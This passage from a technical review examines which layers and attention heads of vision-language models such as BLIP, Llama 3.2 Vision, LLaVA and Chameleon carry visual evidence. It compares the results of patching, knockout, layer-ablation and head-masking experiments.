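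The comparison also shows that BLIP's repeated access to the corrupted image can't by itself explain why later layers stood out in the runs with noise. In the runs with matched pictures, later layers still attend to the wrong photograph after a patch, yet patching earlier layers has a clear effect. The kind of corruption must matter as well, perhaps because a picture of a goat adds an ordinary amount of evidence for "goat", whereas the inflated noisy image tokens overwhelm whatever the experimenter has restored.

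Golovanevsky and colleagues also argue that Palit and colleagues could not show how BLIP combines image and text because they focused on the decoder. This criticism is only partly fair, since Palit and colleagues also patched the question encoder. The objection to noise is better founded.

The layer 3 result calls for caution. The correct answer was one of two words in the question, so the peak may mark where BLIP matches a given word to the picture. A question like "What is the color of the animal?" doesn't contain its answer. The sample is also selective. BLIP answered only 16 per cent of the scene questions correctly, under a scoring rule that counted differences in capitalisation and verb endings as errors, and 45 and 66 per cent of the questions in the other two datasets. When Golovanevsky and colleagues patched single cross-attention heads, the important ones ranged from layer 0 to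 layer 9, so visual information very likely enters at other layers too.

### Switching off half the layers of Llama 3.2 Vision

BLIP is a small model from 2022. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, from June 2026, reports the largest test on a more recent cross-attention model, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision. The researchers switched off some of its cross-attention layers without retraining it, then compared its scores with those of the intact model on seven benchmarks, using up to 5,000 questions from each.

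If the paper numbers the model's 100 layers as the Hugging Face file does, the window from 10 to 65 contains eleven of the 20 cross-attention layers (every fifth layer from 13 to 63), and the window from 15 to 65 contains ten. The scores below are percentages of the intact model's score.

| Active cross-attention layers | Number | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Spatial (CV-Bench) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
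| 10 to 65 | 11 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| Only those outside 10 to 65 | 9 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| 15 to 65 | 10 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Only those outside 15 to 65 | 10 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The split at 15 to 65 is more informative because both halves have ten layers. The model kept almost all of its performance with the ten middle layers but lost more than half of it with the ten at the edges. The number of layers cannot explain this gap, so their position matters a great deal.

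In both successful runs, cross-attention layers 3 and 8 and the seven from 68 to 98 were off. At least on these benchmarks, the model could do without direct access to the image in the first tenth and last third of the network, though it scored about 3 per cent lower on open-ended questions and on CV-Bench, which tests spatial understanding.

The two windows differ only by cross-attention layer 13, so comparing them tests that layer. Switching it off as well lowered scores by between 2.5 and 4.4 points in each of the three groups. Adding it to the outer nine layers raised the open-ended score from 45.0 to 48.0 and left CV-Bench almost unchanged. Layer 13 seems to be useful alongside the other middle layers but does little for a model that lacks them.

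Attention patterns might not have revealed any of this. Lee and colleagues found that in the smaller 11B version, attention to the image hardly changes from one cross-attention layer to the next. If that holds in the 90B model, layers with similar attention patterns can differ greatly in how much the answer depends on them.

### What the averages leave out

The overall figure of 103.5 makes the outer layers look slightly harmful only because of gains in the multiple-choice group, which supplies four of the seven benchmarks in the average. Removing the outer layers may change how the model words its answers, so that it follows the required format more often. The intact Llama seems to have trouble with format. It scored 0.0 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, while most of the other models in the paper scored above 80. A model that describes pictures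 competently would not get every POPE question wrong through poor vision. The paper does not explain the zero, but it attributes similar failures of another model, Cambrian-8B, to badly formatted answers.

The bottom row, for the run with only the layers outside 15 to 65, has no scores for the English and Chinese versions of MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its average of 44.6 therefore covers five benchmarks instead of seven. The apparent improvement from 39.5 may be due more to the missing scores than to the extra layer.

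The seven benchmarks in the Llama comparison are also a narrow selection. The paper tested its other models on twenty, including chart reading, object counting and captioning. The Llama comparison omits these three tasks, where one might expect additional access to the picture to help. In the VISOR experiments, changes in architecture affected tasks that need detail quite differently from tasks that need only a rough impression.

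The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline for Llama without the image. Many benchmark questions can be answered by guessing, so keeping 39.5 per cent of the intact score does not mean that the outer layers supply 39.5 per cent of the visual evidence. The paper does report scores without images for several joint-attention models. Excluding Cambrian-8B, which had formatting failures, these models kept 45 to 52 per cent of their scores on the same seven benchmarks, and 51 to 61 per cent on the five benchmarks behind the figure of 44.6.

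With only its outer cross-attention layers, Llama kept a smaller share of its full performance than other models kept without the image. *ViCA* reports a similar floor for a different model on a different set of nine benchmarks, where blocking all attention from text to image lowered performance by 53.8 per cent, to about 46 per cent of the original. These results stand in for Llama's own score without images, which is missing, and Llama may guess less well than those models or format its guesses badly. Still, the simplest reading is that the outer layers alone gave it little or no usable information about the picture.

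Another result in the Llama study fits this. For each benchmark, the team measured how much the score depends on the image:

image reliance = (score with image − score without image) / score with image

Image reliance is the fraction of a benchmark score that models lose without the picture, so a benchmark on which they score 80 with it and 20 without it has an image reliance of 0.75. The team averaged this over four other models. The window from 10 to 65 tended to have a larger advantage over the layers outside it on benchmarks with higher image reliance, and the correlation was strong. This fits the idea that the outer layers leave the model mostly guessing, though with so few benchmarks the correlation adds only modest support.

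The late layers may still contribute something in the intact model. By layer 68, the text's hidden states, which supply the queries, normally contain image information from about a dozen earlier cross-attention layers. With the middle layers off, the late layers receive hidden states quite unlike those in training, and they might fail for that reason even if they normally add some detail. The successful runs support a firmer conclusion, because they show directly that the model can answer these questions without the late layers.

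The windows are also wide, so the test does not show whether all ten layers from 18 to 63 are needed or whether three or four account for most of the effect. The failed runs kept both the early and the late outer layers, so the test does not separate their effects. Runs with narrower windows, and runs that keep each end of the network by itself, would settle both questions with fairly little compute.

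### Flamingo's gates and models trained with fewer layers

Flamingo offers tentative evidence that late layers carry visual information. Its 3-billion-parameter version has a cross-attention layer before each of its 24 language-model layers, and tanh gates scale the output of the added layers. Alayrac and colleagues plotted these gates over training. All the gates moved away from their starting value of zero early in training, and their absolute values tended to be larger in deeper layers.

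Alayrac and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the size of the signal before the gate may also vary with depth. If a layer has an output of length 10 and a gate of 0.2, it adds a vector of length 2 to the hidden state. A deeper layer with an output of length 2 and a gate of 0.8 adds a vector of length only 1.6. The effect on the answer also depends on the size of the hidden state and on how later layers process the added vector. A layer with a gate of exactly zero would contribute nothing, but no gate stayed at zero. The plot shows that training made use of every layer, but not which layers the answers depend on.

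The same paper provides better evidence by comparing retrained models. Alayrac and colleagues trained versions of the 3B model with cross-attention at every layer, every second layer, every fourth layer, or only once in the middle. The overall scores, averaged over five captioning and question-answering benchmarks, were 70.7, 68.2, 68.8 and 59.8 respectively. Reducing the cross-attention layers from 24 to six lowered the score by about two points, and a single layer in the middle still achieved 85 per cent of the score with all 24.

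On COCO captions, Flamingo scored 71.5 with a single cross-attention layer, against 86.5 for the full version. Guessing cannot account for most of the single-layer score, since the Llama study's joint-attention models all scored below 10 on the same measure when run without images. Flamingo's prompts included four worked examples, which may have helped a little, but one cross-attention layer evidently conveys much of the visual information.

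The comparison shows that a single cross-attention layer can work in the middle, but not that the middle is the best place for it, because Alayrac and colleagues did not report a model with its only cross-attention layer near the start or the end. *Fusing Visual and Textual Representations via Multi-layer Fusing Transformers* (2026), a study of question answering in Vietnamese, varied the position. Its best model had three connections between the language model and the image model, at the beginning, middle and end of both. Grouping the connections at any one depth gave worse results. However, each connection joined matching depths of the two networks, so an early connection also supplied less processed image features. The result may therefore owe as much to using several kinds of image features as to adding them at several depths of the language model.

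A retrained model can adapt to the layers it has, so a good score in these retraining results shows that a position can work. The Llama ablation instead switches layers off in a finished model, so it tests which positions that model came to depend on. Llama might have learned to use its outer layers well if it had been trained with only those.

Model builders still space cross-attention layers evenly. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026), a video model with 40 layers, has them at the same eight positions as the 11B Llama. These eight layers hold about 1.7 billion of the model's 10.7 billion parameters, so it would be useful to know whether such a model needs all of them.

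### What "middle to late" can mean

In models with real cross-attention layers, there is reasonable support for the claim that middle layers carry visual evidence, and very little for the claim that late layers do. In Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, the layers that mattered lie between about 13 and 63 per cent of the way through the network. In BLIP, the clearest cross-attention effect with matched pictures comes about a third of the way through the question encoder. The support for late layers consists of results from patching with noise and gate values that their discoverers declined to interpret. Patching with natural pictures gives a different result from patching with noise.

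The Llama study offers an explanation for why the middle layers matter. Text-only language models tend to build the meaning of a passage in their intermediate layers, after early layers have assembled words from fragments and before the final layers prepare the output. Meta trained Llama's cross-attention layers while keeping the language model's weights fixed, so image information had to fit into the model's existing structure. Information about a dog may be most useful where the language model already represents dogs. This is plausible, but the ablation results would be the same if the middle layers mattered for some other reason.

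Late layers do carry visual evidence in one sense. When cross-attention was turned off after layer 63, Llama's remaining text-only layers still ran, and they must have passed on what the text had already taken from the picture, because the model could still answer. No heatmap can show this step. A heatmap from layer 93 would show the attention of a layer that the model apparently doesn't need for most of these questions.

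## Where models without cross-attention layers read the image

A joint-attention model has no separate image layers to switch off, so experimenters have to block attention to the image inside layers that also process text. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, which switched off layers in Llama 3.2 Vision, also ran such tests on six joint-attention models. As in Llama 3.2 Vision, the earliest and latest layers mattered little, but the critical layers came earlier in some models than in others.

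### Blocking the text or freezing the image too

The study tested two interventions on a chosen range of layers: attention knockout from text to image, and layer skipping, which combines that knockout with freezing the image tokens so that they leave the range unchanged. The team averaged the results over six benchmarks, with 2,000 questions from each, on a scale where 1 is the intact model's score and 0 is its score with the image removed from every layer.

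Every model still scored above 0.9 with its first six layers skipped, but skipping about the first half of the network brought the score down to roughly 0. Skipping five consecutive layers at a time did the most damage near layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (about 25 per cent of the way through), layer 12 in InternVL2-8B (about 38 per cent) and layer 16 in OneVision-4B, a 2025 member of the LLaVA family (about 44 per cent).

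By contrast, skipping just a few early layers on text-only questions lowered scores almost to chance. Early layers assemble words from fragments, a step that image tokens apparently don't need.

Skipping and knockout can give different results for the same layers. Suppose that image tokens exchange information about fur, ears and legs in layers 6 to 12, and that text tokens first take in the result at layer 13. Knockout in layers 6 to 12 then does no harm, because the updated image tokens are still available at layer 13. Skipping those layers does harm, because the image tokens reach layer 13 in the state they were in before layer 6.

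OneVision-4B shows this pattern in just those layers, so its image tokens seem to need some processing before their information passes to the text. In LLaVA the two interventions did similar damage, and the study concludes that processing and transfer happen in the same layers. The curves would also look like that if LLaVA's image tokens needed little further processing, since freezing them would then do no extra damage.

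Training experiments point to the same region. The team repeated the last training stage of LLaVA-1.5-7B but updated only layers 6 to 16 of the language model, and the resulting model reached 98.9 per cent of the fully trained model's performance. Updating only the other 21 layers gave 93.7 per cent. The gap was smaller for OneVision-4B, at 100.4 versus 98.0 per cent.

Despite these results, early layers may still transfer information in normal use. If text tokens miss something in layer 3, they can still pick it up in layer 10, and the score will not change.

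### An early drop that may not be about the picture

An earlier experiment seemed to show a large transfer of information from the image to the question tokens in the first layers. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-13B six types of question about photographs, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. They then stopped the question tokens from attending to the image in windows of nine layers and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell.

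Blocking the question's attention to image patches lowered the probability of the correct answer most in two ranges of layers. The drop averaged about 60 per cent for windows centred on layers 0 to 4, and was about 21 per cent for windows near layer 10 on four of the six question types. The first drop came mainly from blocking patches outside the objects named in the question, and the second from blocking the objects themselves. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model first transfers a general impression of the scene and then the relevant details.

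*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for the first drop. A head with nothing useful to take in must still put its attention weight somewhere, often on an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight but contributes little information. If image tokens act as sinks in the first layers, blocking them shifts that weight onto text tokens and disrupts the model, even though no visual information was passing to the text.

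To test this, Fan and colleagues blocked text-to-image attention in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on GQA, the source of Zhang's questions, fell from 61.95 to 57.41. When they instead moved all of each text token's image attention onto one randomly chosen image token, accuracy returned to 61.98. That token could still have carried some information about the whole scene, since the vision encoder mixes information across patches. This objection doesn't apply to layers 2 to 7, where system prompt tokens could serve as sinks instead. Blocking the image completely in those layers lowered the average over four benchmarks and two LLaVA models only from 72.6 to 72.1, while blocking it in the first layer alone lowered the average to 65.2.

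This fits the position of Zhang's first drop surprisingly well. A nine-layer window includes the network's first layer when centred on layer 4 but not when centred on layer 5, so the drop covers just the windows in which the sink would be missing. It also makes sense that background patches accounted for most of the drop, because they make up most of the image and probably absorb most of the spare attention.

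The drop in the right answer's probability also may not change the model's answer. A fall from 0.90 to 0.36, for example, is a 60 per cent drop, but the right answer may still be the most probable one. The evidence that information about the general scene is transferred early is therefore weak, at least in the LLaVA models.

The evidence for the second drop is stronger. From about layer 9 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving the attention onto a single image token no longer restored performance and was slightly worse than blocking alone. In layers 9 to 15, hiding the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention lowered GQA accuracy to 54.09, while hiding the 10% that received the least left it at 61.93. Fan and colleagues could also discard all but about 10 of the 576 image tokens once the middle layers had begun to use them, with a loss of 0.7 points.

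### Which text tokens receive the image

Researchers agree less about the path image information takes through the model than about the layers where it moves. In Zhang's account, it moves first to the question tokens and then to the last position of the prompt. Stopping the last position from attending to the question in the middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 30 per cent. Stopping it from attending to the image had little effect, apart from a slight one on open questions about a single object, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

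Kim and colleagues found that almost no image information was transferred to the question. Their prompt asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for the main object in the image and ended with "ASSISTANT:", which marks the start of the model's turn. They blocked image information from reaching one text token at a time. This had a large effect only for the final colon and pieces of the word "ASSISTANT", which they call role tokens. When only the colon and two pieces of the word could receive image information, the model kept 97.7 per cent of the measured logit.

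Before the test, the researchers had already blocked the image for all heads except a small set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the image's effect on the logit. The three tokens preserved 97.7 per cent of that remaining effect, or at least 78 per cent of the full effect (0.977 × 0.80). The test would have missed any excluded heads that normally bring image information into the question tokens.

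Neo and colleagues had suggested a third possibility, that the last token takes object information straight from the image. They asked LLaVA 1.5 questions such as "What is on the bed?", started its answer with "It is a", and blocked the last token from attending to the object and the patches around it. Accuracy fell by 18 per cent with the block in layers 15 to 24, but by no more than 1 per cent in windows that ended at layer 14 or earlier. Even with the block in every layer, the model kept 67 per cent of its accuracy. Kim and colleagues argue that the role tokens explain this, since they could still attend to the object and pass on information about it.

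### Task, prompt or method

All three groups worked on LLaVA-1.5, so a difference between model families can't explain the disagreement, but their questions differed. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether that difference matters. They used activation patching: while the model processed one image, they replaced the question tokens' hidden states in every layer with those from a run on a second image with a different answer, and left the image tokens unchanged. If the model then gives the second image's answer, it relies on information the question tokens have gathered, whereas if it keeps the first image's answer, it gets the information by another route.

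The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with attention knockouts in the last two columns. "Shapes" are simple drawings, and the natural images are mostly photographs.

| Task | Images | Answers that followed the question tokens (%) | Accuracy change, last token blocked from image (points) | Accuracy change, question tokens blocked from image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
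| Naming an object | Natural | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relating two objects | Shapes | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relating two objects | Natural | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locating one object | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Locating one object | Natural | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The route that image information takes to the answer depends on the task. The model relies on the question tokens to say whether a cup is to the left of a plate, but hardly uses them to name an object. When the task is to locate an object, the route varies with the picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model first has to find the object that the question mentions.

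When the question listed the permitted answers, naming an object relied more on the question tokens. Rewording the question without changing the task did not have this effect.

This explains much of the conflict between Kim's and Zhang's results. Kim and colleagues asked an open question about one object, which is the case where the question tokens matter least. Three of Zhang's six question types give the model two options, and two of the others involve a pair of objects.

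Results also depend on the method used. Patching had indicated that the model does not take an object's name from the question tokens, yet when Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the image, the model named objects just as well. They conclude that the model switches to the question tokens when the last token cannot read the image directly. To support this, they gave the model random noise as the image and inserted question-token states from a run on the real picture. The model then named the shape correctly every time, and the object in a natural image 81.9 per cent of the time. The question tokens evidently hold the answer even when the model does not normally use it from there.

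Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked the role tokens, which leaves a gap in this argument. In all their knockouts, information could still have travelled from the image to the last token through the role tokens. The route they call direct may therefore partly be the one that Kim and colleagues found. Blocking the image for the role tokens and the last token together, and then for the question tokens as well, would show whether the model switches routes or whether one route was open throughout.

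### Models that pass the image through one token

The models discussed so far all started as text-only language models and learned to use images later. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch on both text and images and can generate both. In these two models, much of the image information reaches the text through a single token, which marks the end of the image.

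The effect is strongest in Chameleon-7B. On COCO captions, its score fell from 0.48 to 0.04 when text tokens could not attend to the marker, but only to 0.27 when they could not attend to the image tokens. When the researchers replaced the marker's hidden state with one from a picture of a different animal, the model favoured the other animal in about 90 per cent of cases. The swap worked only from about 30 per cent of the way through the network, which suggests that by then the marker holds most of the information it passes on.

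Emu3 shows a milder form of this pattern. The same swap worked about 75 per cent of the time, and on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, blocking the image tokens hurt performance more than blocking the marker.

LLaVA-OneVision showed no such bottleneck. Blocking its end-of-image marker left its VQAv2 score at 0.80, while blocking its image tokens reduced the score to 0.00. The zero exaggerates the contrast, because LLaVA models that received no picture in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* still got about 40 per cent of VQAv2 questions right by guessing. Blocking the image tokens must have disrupted the model in some way besides hiding the image, possibly by removing the attention sink that Fan and colleagues describe.

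Serra and colleagues propose three causes for the bottleneck: learning to generate images, training from scratch, and an image encoder that stores local visual detail instead of concepts close to language. Learning to generate images can't be enough by itself, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images and have no bottleneck. Those two models both start from a pretrained language model and use encoders closer to language, so the comparison doesn't separate the other two causes. Further training can remove the bottleneck. After being trained further with the marker hidden, Emu3 could work without it with little loss in performance.

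In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token receives 66 to 86 per cent of the attention from text to the image, yet its hidden state holds almost no information about which animal is in the picture. High attention would therefore have been a poor guide to which token carries the image's content.

### Why the reported depth varies

Some of the variation comes from the models. The most damaging window lies at 25 per cent of the depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B and at 44 per cent in OneVision-4B, but the two models differ in their language model, vision encoder and amount of training data, so it is unclear which difference explains the shift. Fan's three-stage account also fits some models better than others. Pruning image tokens according to it lowered GQA scores by 1.7 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.2 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 4.8 for InternVL2.5-8B.

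The task affects the route that image information takes more than the layers where it moves. Zhang and colleagues found the same critical layers for all six question types, though the size of the effect varied. But the route can also affect which layers matter, because information that goes through the question tokens has to leave the image tokens early enough for a second transfer to the last token. A direct transfer to the last token can happen later, which may be why Neo and colleagues found their largest effect in later layers.

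Much of the rest comes from what researchers measure. The results below are all for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers.

| What the test looks for | Layer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five-layer window where removing the image does most damage | around 8 | *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* |
| Text starts to depend on image content | around 9 | Fan and colleagues |
| Last position groups pictures by what they show | 12 | *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* |
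| A simple classifier can get the answer from the last position | around 14 | *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* |
| Blocking the object from the last token does most damage | 15 to 24 | Neo and colleagues |
| Remaining image tokens stop affecting the last position | 23.9 on average | Fan and colleagues |
| Image tokens come closest to the object's name | 25.7 on average | Neo and colleagues |

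The last row comes from the logit lens, which uses the model's final output step to turn a hidden state from an earlier layer into words. The result suggests that image tokens become most word-like at about the point where text tokens have stopped drawing information from them. Even in the best layer for each picture, only 23.7 per cent of the tokens on an object decoded to its name. How easily a token can be decoded is therefore a poor guide to when the model uses it.

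The length of the answer also matters. Fan and colleagues let LLaVA-1.5-7B process the whole prompt, then deleted the stored keys and values of the image tokens before it continued writing. Accuracy fell only from 62.0 to 61.7 on GQA, where answers are a word or a short phrase, but the score fell from 31.2 to 26.1 on MM-Vet, which requires longer answers. Models seem to keep using the image tokens when they write longer answers, but most of the experiments above tested only the first word.

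The final layers can change that first word without using the picture. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position in LLaVA-1.5-13B. About halfway through the network, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from near 0 to between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the question type. In later layers it fell again, and the capitalized form of the word replaced the lower-case one.

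## Which heads carry the evidence and what they do

The layer experiments don't identify which heads carry the evidence. Researchers have picked out individual heads in two ways. Some intervene on each head and keep the ones that change the answer most. Others look at each head's attention map and keep the ones whose attention falls neatly on an object. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which researchers have examined both ways, the two methods picked different heads, which suggests that a neat attention map is not a good sign of a head's influence on the answer.

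### Three heads in BLIP

Golovanevsky and colleagues tested every cross-attention head in BLIP's question encoder. Using their matched photographs, they copied one head's output at the word for the correct answer from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers changed. In a second version, they kept the picture but replaced both options in the question ("puppy or goat") with two wrong ones from another question. They call a head universal if its effect is two standard deviations above the average on all three of their datasets.

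Three heads passed. In the labels below, layers and heads both count from 0.

| Head | Has an effect when experimenters change | Where it attends | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3.H0 | the picture or the question | the object that the word names, or the mouth if the word is an emotion | object detection |
| L5.H3 | the picture | away from the object, towards a few uninformative patches | object suppression |
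| L0.H11 | the question | evenly, avoiding those uninformative patches | outlier suppression |

The "outliers" are patches that receive very high attention but show nothing relevant, much like attention sinks. On photographs of faces, L5.H3 behaves like L0.H11 and suppresses outliers instead of objects.

BLIP's encoder has 144 cross-attention heads, so about three would pass a threshold of two standard deviations on any one dataset even if the effects were simply normally distributed. The selection is credible because the same heads passed on all three datasets.

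L0.H11 probably carries little visual evidence, since patching it had no significant effect when the pictures differed. Its queries come from the words, so its output can change with the question while the picture stays the same. The effects of the other two heads depend on the picture, but one of them, L5.H3, attends away from the object. Selecting heads by how well their attention maps match the object would have excluded it. Vision encoders sometimes store information about the whole picture in patches away from the main object, and L5.H3 may matter because it attends to those patches, but Golovanevsky and colleagues did not test this.

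The evidence for what each head does is also weaker than the evidence that the head matters. Patching shows that the output of L3.H0 affects the answer, and the attention map shows that L3.H0 attends to the puppy, but these results don't establish that the head affects the answer by attending to the puppy. A direct test would hide the puppy's patches from this head alone and check whether its effect disappears. The label "object suppression" likewise describes only an attention map. No experiment shows that later layers use the output of L5.H3 to suppress anything.

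All three heads are in the first half of the encoder, in its first, fourth and sixth layers. Counting the answer decoder, they are in the first quarter of the 24 layers between question and answer. Later work on individual heads has mostly studied joint-attention models, so BLIP remains the main source of evidence on individual heads in a cross-attention model. Its best-supported heads are in earlier layers than the claim about middle and later layers would suggest.

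### Heads with good maps

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, searched ten joint-attention models, without further training, for heads whose attention maps could locate an object from a phrase such as "the mug on the left". They ignored the first two layers and applied two filters to the remaining heads.

One filter is the attention sum, the total weight that the last token of the phrase places on image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B a head had to average at least 0.24. The other is spatial entropy, which measures how scattered a map is. To compute it, they mark every patch with above-average attention and group the marked patches that touch each other into clusters. The entropy is

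H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is a cluster's share of all the marked patches. Suppose a map has 20 marked patches. If 18 of them form one cluster and the other two stand alone, H is about 0.39 with natural logarithms. If they form five clusters of four, H is about 1.61. A low value means that the attention is compact, although it may be compact in the wrong place.

The team ran this on 1,000 image-phrase pairs from RefCOCO, a dataset in which each phrase refers to one object in a photograph. For each pair they noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy, then ranked heads by how often they were among these ten. Although the procedure never uses the object's true position, higher-ranked heads tended to have maps that overlapped more with the object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. The team calls the top-ranked heads localization heads.

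One method that needs no training locates an object by smoothing and adding up the attention maps of the top three heads, then drawing a box around the largest bright region. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the correct box for 86.5 per cent of the phrases in RefCOCO's validation set. Shikra-7B, which was trained to write box coordinates, scored 87.0 per cent, and the best earlier method without training scored 65.0 per cent.

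Using both filters gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 an accuracy of 87.2 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for the attention sum alone and 31.3 per cent for spatial entropy alone. Accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent when the team chose the three most compact maps separately for each picture instead of keeping the same three heads throughout, presumably because a compact cluster in any single picture may lie on the wrong thing. On the related task of outlining the object, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three and 65.4 with five.

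A few heads therefore carry good information about where an object is, but the model may not use it when it writes. On RefCOCOg, which has longer phrases, the maps reached 82.3 per cent accuracy, while the boxes LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote itself reached 2.92 per cent. The second figure probably understates the model's ability. Schaumlöffel and colleagues got 35 per cent from the same model on other photographs with a stricter measure, so the prompt or the difficulty of the phrases must account for part of the failure. The gap is still large, and Kang and colleagues suggest that localization heads may support the text only indirectly. Their method never changes a head, so it can't measure how much these heads contribute.

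### Why the two lists differ

Golovanevsky and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and reached a nearly opposite conclusion, that its important heads do not ground words in the image. Patching heads at the word for the correct answer hardly changed the logits. Even the strongest head changed them by only 0.016 on average. Patching heads at "Assistant:" changed the logits by up to 0.4, so they ranked heads at that position. The top heads whose attention maps they describe spread their attention over the image instead of focusing on the object.

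The two best localization heads are missing from the table of important heads. Kang and colleagues call them L14 H24 and L14 H13, and their explanation of the notation suggests that they count from 1. The table counts from 0, so these heads would be L13.H23 and L13.H12 there. It lists no heads from layer 13 and only heads 4 and 28 from layer 14, so both are absent whichever way Kang and colleagues count.

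The evidence is too limited to support the claim that LLaVA's important heads do not ground text in the image. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe attention maps only for the roughly seven heads that had an effect under both kinds of corruption. Their table lists twelve more heads, all in layers 14 to 20, that had an effect only when the image changed. These twelve are the most likely to carry visual evidence, but the paper does not describe where they attend.

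The maps also show attention from different tokens. Localization heads are ranked by their attention from the end of a descriptive phrase, whereas Golovanevsky and colleagues looked at attention from "Assistant:". The same head can focus on the mug from one of these positions and spread its attention evenly from the other.

Even for the same token and question, a head can locate an object without having much effect on the answer. A head might attend to the right patches when the model reads "mug" and add information about the mug to that token's hidden state. But if no later layer uses that information, or another head also supplies it, patching the head will change little. BLIP's L5.H3 shows the reverse, with a clear effect even though its attention map avoids the object.

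### Maps taken while the model writes

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, chose heads by their attention maps and then tested them by intervention. They asked models to write the coordinates of a box around an object and recorded attention from the answer tokens. A head's score is the average share of its attention that falls inside the true box. For example, a head that puts 0.2 of its attention there when the model writes one coordinate and 0.4 when it writes the next would score 0.3 for that picture. They call the top-scoring heads visual retrieval heads.

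They tried eight ways of scoring heads and judged each by how much accuracy fell when they masked the 20 highest-ranked heads. The choice of token mattered most. Masking heads selected by attention from the output lowered accuracy far more than masking heads selected by attention from the prompt, as localization heads are. In four Qwen and InternVL models, masking localization heads lowered accuracy on RefCOCO less than masking the same number of visual retrieval heads. The comparison does not include LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it is the most direct evidence so far that a head with a good attention map may have less influence than other heads.

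Park and colleagues masked the top 20 visual retrieval heads in each of eleven models, which lowered the accuracy of written bounding boxes by up to 80 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell to about 7 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when they masked 20 random heads. The model still wrote valid boxes but put them in the wrong places, so the damage was fairly specific to localization.

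Random heads are a weak control because most heads in a large model do little for any one task. Heads chosen by other methods are a stricter control. These included localization heads and heads that earlier work had linked to finding a passage in a long text or reading text in a picture, and masking them also did less damage.

The heads also matter for questions that do not ask for a box. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

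| Benchmark | What it tests | Intact | 20 random heads masked | 20 visual retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAW | attributes such as colour | 63.8 | 63.7 | 40.5 |
| Spatial457 | spatial reasoning | 68.2 | 67.2 | 36.0 |
| SpatialRGPT | spatial reasoning | 36.1 | 39.5 | 21.8 |
| CV-Bench | vision-centred questions | 75.1 | 71.9 | 53.3 |
| MMStar | vision-centred questions | 58.3 | 56.8 | 47.9 |
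| CountBenchQA | counting | 83.9 | 84.1 | 61.5 |
| MathVista | visual mathematics | 71.5 | 72.0 | 61.7 |

Park and colleagues tested four models this way, and the losses ranged from 9.4 to 41.3 points. Performance fell much less on answering questions than on writing bounding boxes. Guessing explains part of the remaining performance, since several of these benchmarks are multiple choice, but other heads very likely bring in visual evidence too.

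### How many heads matter

Kim and colleagues blocked one head at a time in their object-naming test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In 80 per cent of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the image's effect on the answer's logit. Either hardly any head matters, or many heads contribute and the others compensate when one is blocked (self-repair).

To tell these apart, they developed a method called head attribution. For each picture they choose three quarters of the model's heads at random. They block those heads from reading the image and record the logit of the right answer. They repeat this 10,000 times with different random choices. The logit is rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every head blocked scores 0. They then fit a linear model:

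predicted logit = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄

Here x is 1 if a head can read the image in that run and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. A head's coefficient θ estimates how much the logit rises when that head can read the image.

Suppose two heads are duplicates, so either one is enough for the full logit. Each is blocked in about three quarters of the random runs. When one is blocked, letting the other read the image raises the logit from 0 to 1. Each head therefore gets a coefficient of about 0.75, so this method finds both.

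Kim and colleagues fitted the model on 80 per cent of the runs and tested it on the rest. The fitted model explained 82 per cent of the variation in the logit for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and between 77 and 92 per cent across ten models. A sum of separate contributions is therefore a good approximation, although the example of the twins shows that it can't be exact. The runs also used a badly damaged model, in which only 256 of 1,024 heads could read the image.

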